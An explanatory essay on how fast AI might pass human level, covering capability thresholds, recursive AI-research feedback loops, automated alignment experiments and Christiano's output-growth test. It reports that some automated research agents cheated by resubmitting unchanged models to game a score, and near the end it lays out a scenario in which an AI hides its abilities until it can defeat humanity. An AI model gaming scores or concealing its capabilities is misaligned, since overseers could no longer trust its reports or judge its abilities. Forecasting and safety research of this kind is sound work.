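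If accumulated knowledge explains most of the difference, AI can't repeat the human jump in the same way, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing from the start. They are much worse at adding to that knowledge by learning from their own experience. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If an insight fixed that, thousands of copies could share whatever any one of them learned, and their knowledge might grow much faster than human culture did. AI systems can already keep notes, a weak version of the same ability, so the change would be less abrupt.

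### Larger brains and hidden thresholds

If brain size explains the difference between people and chimpanzees, a developer might get a comparable gain from using a few times as much hardware. AI Impacts adds that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among people, and that differences in human intelligence seem to matter a great deal for some abilities, such as devising new theories in physics.

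The problem with this argument is that developers can buy more hardware at any time. If more hardware made AI dramatically better, they would already be using huge amounts of it as AI approached human level. Ability would jump only if such large gains from hardware suddenly became possible, and AI Impacts knew of no reason to expect that unless someone found a new algorithm.

The growth of language models fits this reply so far. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-2, which is more than three fourfold increases in a row. The improvement was impressive but did not resemble the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

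Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a later increase might make ability jump. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if humans crossed a threshold to general intelligence, AI probably can too. They don't claim to know where that threshold is. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or AI might need an entirely different architecture. In remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment, Soares left open whether AI has such a threshold.

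Each increase in size without a jump in ability is some evidence against a threshold that size alone can cross. The evidence is weak, because an observer who had seen only the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees would have had no reason to expect the step from chimpanzees to humans to be so different. According to Lawfare's critique of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle what will happen before the first superhuman AI. If there is no threshold, people will probably have years of experience with nearly as capable systems before then.

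### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky also compares AI to the nuclear bomb. A country either has a bomb or it doesn't, and no slightly worse nuclear bomb comes first as a warning.

The physics of a chain reaction shows how a small change can matter so much. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes k more on average, then after n rounds a single split has led to a round of:

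kⁿ splits

Yudkowsky compares a k of 0.999 with a k of 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the first gives 0.00005 splits, so the reaction has died out, while the second gives about 22,000. An engineer who raised k a little at a time would see almost no effect until it passed 1. Yudkowsky had in mind AI that improves itself, but any process that feeds on its own output can behave like this.

He gives other examples of inventors who found the crucial idea instead of enlarging something that already existed. The Wright brothers did not succeed by quadrupling the wingspan of a plane that couldn't fly. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95 per cent of its ideas and 10 per cent of its transactions.

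Christiano can answer with computers, ships and chess programs, which all improved gradually. But examples on either side don't settle much. Large jumps are rare in any one technology, but nuclear weapons did cause one, so the answer depends on which technologies AI resembles.

Christiano thinks AlphaGo was such a leap over earlier Go programs because too few people had cared enough about computer Go to make the smaller improvements in between. He expects far fewer such leaps in AI if companies invest hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in it.

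AI also differs from a bomb in that people already pay for AI that falls well short of human level at some things, while nuclear material with a k just below 1 is no use as a bomb. The comparison works better for achievements that need many abilities at once, such as running a company with no human help, because an AI that can do nearly all of that still needs a person.

### Intelligence as one algorithm

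A simple invention may take only one step to discover, and if it is very valuable, that step can be a huge advance. AI Impacts considered whether intelligence might be like this. Evolution found it relatively quickly, and some people think Go requires nearly all the mental moves needed for a wide range of intellectual work. Others pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered several board games with one method, as a jump that had already happened.

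AI Impacts was not convinced that a missing insight would make ability jump. People have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps. AlphaZero may have been far better than earlier programs at playing several games, but it was unclear whether anyone had tried very hard to build a program that could play several games.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, made a much more detailed case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human brain has and language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units of much the same design. That design has to fit into a rather small genome. Yet without modification it has let people invent farming, science and rockets, which our ancestors on the African savannah had no need for.

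According to Byrnes, language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This makes them useful early but limits them to what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did by playing games against itself. Early versions would be unimpressive, but once one could understand things as well as a person, little would stop it from going further.

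He guesses that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, the same step takes millions. It might take two years, or it might happen within a single training run. He thinks a human-level system could train on something like one gaming graphics card, using less than a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. None of this requires AI to improve itself. He expected the new kind of AI to arrive in probably 5 to 25 years.

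In Byrnes's scenario, a new kind of AI will attract little money or attention until it can do something that language models can't. As language models improve, the new kind can develop for longer without most people noticing, much as planes became faster before they could cross the Atlantic. But better language models would make the jump smaller, because the new AI would be replacing something more capable.

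One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable ideas rarely lie unused for years, but he cites exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also notes that mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and that a proof can be hard to find without being complicated.

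AI helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which supports his point that a long record of failure does not show that success is far away. But he also expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like a search engine or a programming library, and AI's recent record in mathematics is hard to reconcile with that.

Byrnes still thinks that most of the models' abilities come from imitation, as he argues in his 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. One reason is that a model learns something from every token it imitates, while reinforcement learning needs vastly more tokens to teach it anything new. He may be right about that, but in mathematics the models have clearly gone beyond what people knew, so any remaining ceiling is more likely to be in work whose results are harder to check.

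### Would a weaker version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* that he expects a weaker version of any new method to come first, running on a huge number of computers and perhaps combined with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research. He also argues that a simple core doesn't mean quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but getting them this far took many years.

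Greenblatt also disputes how fast an AI like AlphaZero moves past the human level. He estimates that a tenfold increase in computing raised it by two to four standard deviations of human skill at Go. To go from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman level at 7.5, it would need roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing. For future AI that is matching the best people, he expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. The same climb would then multiply the computing needed by:

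10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000

Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how much computing the first human-level version needs. If it trains on a single graphics card, as Byrnes expects, a large company could supply 38,000 times as much computing almost immediately. If it already uses all the computing in the company's data centres, the company would have to find better algorithms or wait years for enough new chips.

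Another participant argued that evolution can keep a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many improvements that were each useful. Researchers might then find a few of them, build a moderately capable AI and need much longer to find the rest. But as someone else replied, people copying a finished design may not find its parts in an order that makes each one useful when it is found. Steam engines developed from cruder working engines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

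Byrnes agrees that early versions will be worse, but thinks they will do nothing impressive until they are almost complete. Greenblatt doubts this, partly because developers could get useful results sooner by combining the new method with imitation of human data. Byrnes expects imitation to interfere, because a person who hears something they don't understand asks about it, whereas a language model learns to repeat it.

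The history of language models offers some evidence on how quickly a new method matures. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that, apart from the switch to well-tuned transformers (the design behind today's language models), better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that the saving might break down like this:

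6 (cheaper hardware) × 8 (better data) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better engineering) = 600

If people get close to the best version of an algorithm this quickly, a brain-like AI might also mature soon after someone discovers it. But the breakdown is a guess. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, does not think the comparison is strong evidence either way.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) questions whether a vastly better algorithm exists. People seem to learn from much less data. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles, but the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning to see, move and predict what others will do. The post cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed the visual cues that people rely on in a simple video game, for instance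 by turning recognisable objects into plain blocks. Players took over 20 minutes to finish the game with the main cues hidden, compared with less than two minutes with them visible.

If prior experience explains most of the difference, then AI probably needs more computing power to learn as people do, and superintelligence won't run on a gaming graphics card. Byrnes answered that no known general method could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He also pointed out that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, even though most sensory data is visual. The post's author agreed that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

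Scott Alexander expects a new kind of AI to continue the existing trend. He argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that companies will keep enlarging language models as long as that works. If it stops working, they will try other ideas that are already available, and progress will most likely resume from the same level and at the same rate.

A new method may not be far away. Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, by which the wait for the next advance is as likely as not to be longer than the time since the last one. If the last came a years ago, the chance of another within t years is:

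t ÷ (t + a)

The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, which gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years. He notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger models, and companies now have the computers to build them much faster. A better method could therefore be running at full scale within months, which makes the smooth continuation he describes less certain.

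### Sudden gains in language models

Language models have sometimes seemed to gain abilities abruptly. In 2022 researchers reported that scores on certain tests stayed low as models grew and then rose sharply, and called these gains "emergent abilities". In 2023 other researchers found that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly right answers.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model must get all of them right to succeed. At 90 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds 35 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. An improvement of nine percentage points at each step therefore raises the success rate by 55 points.

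| Accuracy per step | One-step task | Ten-step task | Hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Performance rises sharply at different times for tasks of different lengths, so the average over a mixture of them improves more evenly. The average of the three tasks rises from 42 to 75 and then to 96 per cent. An economy that uses AI for many kinds of work is more like the mixture than like any single test.

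The scoring effect explains why a test score can jump, but the jump still matters to people who need the whole task done. One wrong step invalidates a proof, and one serious bug can make a program useless. These people will see AI go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, even though its accuracy at each step improved smoothly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed partly about this. The writer Gwern pointed out that GPT-3's abilities came as a surprise even though its skill at predicting text had followed the earlier trend. The prediction score didn't show when the model would become useful. Yudkowsky concluded that a smooth trend is not much comfort if nobody knows which point on it matters. Christiano replied that he was willing to predict gradual change in things people do care about, such as the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it and its scores on existing tests.

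The same problem came up in 2026, when a forecaster could have predicted OpenAI's perplexity scores fairly well and still missed the mathematical results that came with them.

### Supplying the last missing skill

Even an insight that matters for only one skill can cause a jump in what AI can do. In the example with five skills, AI passes people at four of them between 2020 and 2027 and at the fifth in 2035. Suppose the fifth depends on one idea, and AI goes from useless to human level at it within weeks of someone finding that idea in 2035. AI would then meet the all-skills standard within those weeks, having passed people at the other four skills 8 to 15 years earlier without a jump in any of them.

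Only work that needs the fifth skill would change suddenly, because people would already be using AI for the rest. For instance, the missing skill might be lasting learning from experience. AI could write proofs and computer code without it. But an AI that also learned from months in a job, as an employee does, could apply its speed and knowledge to long projects that people previously had to manage.

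An insight would let AI use these leads most directly if developers could add it to existing systems. Byrnes's brain-like AI would learn from scratch, so it would not inherit what language models can do, although it could use them as tools. If developers combined the new method with language models, as Greenblatt suggests, they would probably get useful results earlier and progress would be smoother. But the new method could make a large difference without being very good by itself, because the existing system would already be far ahead of people at most other things.

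## Whether AI that does AI research would shorten the transition

If AI did AI research, it could reach human level at its last few skills much sooner. Better AI would speed up the research, which would produce better AI, and the cycle could repeat. Ordinary improvements would arrive faster and faster, so the speedup would not depend on anyone finding one missing insight.

### How the loop works

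Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers, and those researchers find a way to make their own software twice as efficient. The same chips can now run 20,000. The larger group then looks for the next doubling, which is probably harder to find because researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first.

Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, even though AI is doing all the research. Feedback alone is not enough for acceleration, as Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* points out. A savings account earns interest on its interest, but at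 a fixed rate its balance grows by the same percentage every year.

The simplest version of the model has a fixed number of chips and no human researchers. If C is the total research effort so far, software efficiency is proportional to Cʳ. So is the number of AI researchers, and therefore the speed at which C grows. Efficiency doubles each time C grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), and it follows that:

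time for each doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the previous doubling

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, would take:

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 8 days | 1.7 years |

None of these cases contains a discontinuity. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before, so a forecaster who expected each doubling to take as long as the last would never be far wrong. Yet progress becomes almost three times as fast within about three years. When r is 2, the last few doublings take days or weeks, and most people would probably experience them as a jump even though growth is still continuous. The model must break down eventually, since software cannot become infinitely efficient.

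The pace could still jump at the start if a company replaced most of its human researchers with much better AI researchers all at once. But as Grace pointed out, that requires AI's usefulness in research to have jumped already.

### What faster research does to AI's leads

The feedback loop of AI improving AI requires only the skills used in AI research, so it can start before any system is human-level at everything. Its effect on Grace's claim depends on which skills the extra research improves.

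In the earlier example with five skills, AI passes people at the first four in 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2027, and at skill E in 2035. Suppose AI takes over the research in 2027 and makes progress four times as fast. The table gives AI's lead on the other four skills when it reaches human level at E, measured in years of progress at the old rate.

| What speeds up in 2027 | Human level at all five | Lead on A | Lead on B | Lead on C | Lead on D |
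|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2035 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Every skill | 2029 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Only E | 2029 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Only E, while work on the others stops | 2029 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Every skill except E | 2035 | 39 | 36 | 34 | 32 |

If progress on every skill speeds up equally, the first human-level system is just as far ahead in ability as it would have been in 2035, but it arrives six years earlier. Grace's claim is as true as before, but people have less time to prepare for the system.

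Developers could instead aim the extra research at the weakest skill, E, which would shrink the leads. If a substantial lead means at least four years of progress at the old rate, the system has one on three of the five skills when only E speeds up. If developers also stop working on the other skills, it has a substantial lead on only two, and the claim fails in that case.

The case in which E does not speed up deserves to be taken more seriously, because AI can do research most easily where experiments are cheap and a computer can score the results, and those are mostly the skills at which AI is already strong. If AI research did not speed up progress at all on a skill such as handling objects, the date of human-level AI would not move, but the first system to qualify would be even further ahead at everything else. A likely outcome is that AI research speeds up progress on every skill somewhat,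 and on the easily checked ones most. Human-level AI would then come sooner and be more uneven.

### Estimates of the speed

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of the cognitive work people do to being able to do all of it. His model tied AI's ability to its "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. He estimated how much more effective compute the transition would require, then calculated how quickly companies could supply it through higher spending, better chips and better software, with AI doing a growing share of the research. His central estimate for the transition was about three years.

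Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, later argued that AI able to do AI research could set off a runaway loop of this kind by improving software, without any more chips. They looked at past evidence on how much research effort improves AI algorithms and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, which means that r in the model above could be greater than 1.

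*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates the size of the effect. Besides r, the results depend on how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, how far software is from its limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. In his summary of the paper, Davidson gives about a 60 per cent chance that the loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance for more than ten years of progress. A year of progress here means the amount made in a recent year, when companies improved both chips and software, so software gains alone would have to match the two combined.

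The paper uses a rough estimate from Ryan Greenblatt to show what a large explosion might involve. A developer might start with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. After a millionfold gain in software efficiency, it might have 30 million, each far better than any human expert and thinking 120 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that they had not stressed this enough and that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The objection is fair, because the equations only show what follows from a given r, and researchers have to infer r from a period when people did nearly all the research.

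The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, covers the earlier stages as well in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model predicts when AI will be able to do all of a developer's coding, and when it will be much better than the best people at virtually every mental task. Between the two, AI has to acquire research taste, the judgement that guides a researcher's choice of problems and methods. The model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous one did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding.

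That date is very uncertain. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model can move it from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last. METR's own model doesn't use time horizons and predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research by about 2032. But it treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it is of little use for predicting how fast AI would progress after that.

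The loop may also spread beyond software. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that even if the software loop never starts or soon fades, AI could still improve the technology for making chips, and eventually the whole process of producing them. They expect these loops to start more gradually but think they could also become very fast. Building factories takes physical skills, where AI is weakest, so the software loop will probably come first.

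### Computing power and experiments

The main objection to a fast software loop is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power that software can't create. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Suppose a company spends half its research budget on researchers and half on computing for experiments, and AI then supplies unlimited free researchers. Under the formula that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. If it is 0.5, research output doubles and then stops rising. At 0.3, output rises by only about a third, while at 0.75 it rises eightfold. At 1 or above, there is no limit. Much of the disagreement about a software explosion is about this number, and nobody has yet been able to observe what a huge increase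 in researchers would achieve with the same chips.

Better software relaxes the limit somewhat. If it halves the computing needed to train a given model, researchers can run twice as many experiments of that size. This helps if small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models, but much less if researchers must test each idea at the largest scale possible, because those tests will use up whatever computing there is.

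Good judgement can also reduce the need for chips. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, describes this judgement as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same number of them.

Time is a separate constraint, because training a leading model from scratch takes months. If every round of the loop needed a three-month training run, there could be only four rounds a year. Eth and Davidson consider both this bottleneck and the cost of experiments, and conclude that a runaway loop could get around them. Developers could, for instance, improve a model they have already trained, or use more efficient software to train an equally good model in half the time. Both options have drawbacks. A shorter training run, for example, gives up some of the improvement a full one would have brought.

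OpenAI also expects computing power to become a tighter limit as AI removes other obstacles, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). So far, the company's researchers are still running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although OpenAI had also given them more computing power.

### Research with a score to improve

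In some parts of AI research, AI already does very well by itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. Five agents worked on each problem for up to two days. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model on one chip, and measured how much its scores improved. They then shared their results and tried again.

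For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost roughly $130 for that time, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips. The researchers paid the human participants $150 an hour.

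The contest was uneven because people submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison of people and AI. But being able to make 150 attempts is a real advantage, and AI's speed and low cost should give it this kind of advantage in any field where an attempt takes little time and money.

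The agents did no better starting from a person's idea than choosing their own direction. This suggests that they didn't need human guidance on these problems, though they had all first read the same survey of earlier human work. They also tried a fairly narrow range of methods. On the flattery problem, 98 per cent of their methods were variations on one known approach.

In another experiment, which comes closer to the loop itself, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours of trial and error, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated test of its behaviour. The version Anthropic released, after its full safety training, scored 72 per cent. The agents could change only the data, not the training method, and the test covered only the ten problems they were working on.

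All of this depended on the agents having a score to improve and being able to measure it within an hour. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, so each experiment would be slow. They worry that safety research could fall behind capability research, where results come sooner. About 2.4 per cent of the agents' methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

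Mistakes may go unnoticed where there is no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much research on making AI safe consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Even an AI that did this research honestly could produce convincing work with systematic errors, leaving people wrongly confident that the next system is safe.

### Research inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how AI is changing a developer's own research. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the rise may be due to changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

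The agents' abilities are as uneven in AI research as elsewhere. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code to run finished models. The tasks that AI does badly will limit how much it can speed up the research as a whole.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

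An effect on the pace of progress is harder to see. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news story, reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is about 17 per cent higher. Meanwhile, the amount of work that agents did each day for each OpenAI researcher grew elevenfold between May and October 2026, from half a working day to 5.7 working days.

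Much of that work is too recent to have affected the models in the index, so a larger effect may still appear. OpenAI's perplexity scores show a sharp acceleration from February 2026, but bigger training runs could also have caused it, and the rapid improvement began before most of the growth in agents' work.

The companies think the feedback loop is becoming significant. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic warned in a stock market filing, quoted in his *AI #193*, that it might imminently meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Developers have an interest in impressing investors, though they also have a legal duty to disclose risks in such filings.

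### Deciding what is worth trying

OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the central ideas behind its recent models. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas in their work on GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

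AI mostly does worse than people on tests of research judgement. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. AI models were then shown 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had clear preferences, and had to pick the preferred proposal in each. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Another researcher would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

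With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. Both scored close to 50 per cent, so being good at agentic work does not seem to guarantee good research judgement.

There are reasons to be cautious about the result. A commenter on an online post about *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models had too little chance to think or search the web. More fundamentally, the test measures only agreement with researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could get a poor score.

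Other tests have similar limits but support the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as people did, but rarely the same concrete plans. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones furthest behind the human papers on chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spot flawed methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals and found that current models are persistently too optimistic.

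AI does better at choosing the next step in a project already under way. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, reports that Anthropic compared the steps its models proposed with those researchers had taken in real sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's step was judged better half the time, and Claude Mythos's 60 per cent of the time. If those figures are right, AI already matches researchers at this kind of judgement but still trails them at another.

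Research judgement may therefore be the skill that determines when the loop speeds up. As long as people have to tell the agents what to try, much of the agents' speed goes unused. If a small improvement in judgement made the agents as good as those people at choosing what to try, the pace might rise abruptly.

How abrupt the change would be depends on how much the need for human judgement limits the agents now. One person can choose a direction that keeps many agents busy for days, and two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers already run four or more at once. On problems with a clear score, Chen and colleagues' agents managed without any human direction. The largest change would come in research where someone has to make a difficult choice after every experiment.

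## The forecast of a gradual transition and how to test it

Paul Christiano expects the transition to powerful AI to be gradual, even if AI ends up doing most of the research. He argues that with almost any technology, if people can build something impressive this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, and it would still have been useful. So he expects people to be using weaker AI systems widely, and making a lot of money from them, before any system can transform the world.

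Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He argues that AI will be mediocre at AI research before it is very good at it, and that progress will speed up in stages. He therefore imagines the most powerful systems arriving in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal, whereas people who expect a sudden takeoff tend to imagine a world that still looks fairly normal.

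Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### A test based on world output

Christiano made his forecast testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise the prediction would be almost impossible to disprove, because any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

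World output now grows by about 2.8 per cent a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. So Christiano predicts that world output will grow at around 19 per cent a year for some time before it grows at 100 per cent a year.

To see what kind of growth would pass the test, suppose growth starts at today's rate and the rate then rises by the same proportion every year.

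| Yearly rise in the growth rate | Four-year doubling is complete after | One-year doubling begins after | Christiano's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.1 years | 13.9 years | Right |
| 50% | 6.3 years | 7.4 years | Right |
| 100% | 4.2 years | 4.1 years | Narrowly wrong |
| 200% | 3.0 years | 2.4 years | Wrong |

The dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff is a growth rate that rises by about 93 per cent a year. At that pace, the first year in which output doubles would begin less than four and a half years after growth started to pick up. A "slow takeoff" could therefore take the world from ordinary to unprecedented growth in about four years.

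A slow takeoff may not be safe either. Alexander quotes a commenter who thought Christiano's scenario could be more frightening than Yudkowsky's, because surprising new technologies would keep disrupting plans that people were still carrying out.

When Alexander wrote, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of events a 69 per cent chance, almost the same as Christiano's own estimate of two-thirds. The forecasters' estimate had fallen by about four percentage points after his debate with Yudkowsky.

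### Paying for the jump in advance

One objection to Christiano's case is that a small improvement can make a big difference. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve steadily for years until one can reach the next island. AI might cross a similar threshold, where a small improvement greatly increases its economic value.

AI Impacts answers with its example of gun makers, who would spend so much to reach a valuable bullet speed that the cost would use up most of the gain. Investors who expect a huge payoff from human-level AI should likewise fund it well before it arrives. Some of that money will pay for intermediate systems that would otherwise have come later or not at all, which is why Christiano expects heavy investment to fill in the gaps between successive systems.

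The argument works only if investors foresee the payoff, expect to keep a good share of it, and can speed up progress by spending more. If progress depends on an idea that nobody has had, ten times the budget may not speed it up much. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and does not know how well history supports it.

Even where the argument works, it is mainly about value for money, and bullet speed could still jump. Similarly, a developer might spend so much on a powerful AI that it barely made a profit, and the AI could still be a sudden and dangerous improvement on everything before it. Unlike with guns, most of the cost of software comes before the first copy, so further copies can deliver the improvement at a much lower price.

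### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answers that someone can always find a smooth trend afterwards. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Once researchers work out the right measure, they can draw a graph on which the two years look the same, but that graph would not have helped anyone beforehand.

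He also thinks output may barely change before the decisive systems exist, because governments can delay useful products. He has said that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. Waymo's dealings with regulators partly support his point about delays. But regulators slowed its cars' introduction without keeping them off the roads, and they have much less control over software that people use at a desk.

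AI might also hide what it can do. Suppose an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could defeat humanity. If it wants to build one, its best plan is to seem harmless for the year it takes to reach 800. Output would then grow more slowly than the AI's ability allowed, until it no longer had to pretend. But output would stay flat only if nearly all AI systems at that level held back, because a competitor's system that did its best would show what was possible.

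Yudkowsky also replies that mediocre self-improving AI may indeed come before the excellent kind, but perhaps only a month before, or an hour. People went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is very little time by the standards of evolution.

Alexander was not persuaded. He argued that someone who has walked a thousand miles across a gentle slope needs specific evidence to believe that a huge cliff lies just out of sight. Later events support him on this point. In 2022 he thought OpenAI's programming tool Codex had probably made AI research a little easier, and OpenAI's agents now do many short research tasks by themselves. AI has therefore been a partly useful research assistant for about four years. That rules out the shortest versions of Yudkowsky's timetable for this stage, although the step from partly useful to fully independent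 could still be quick.

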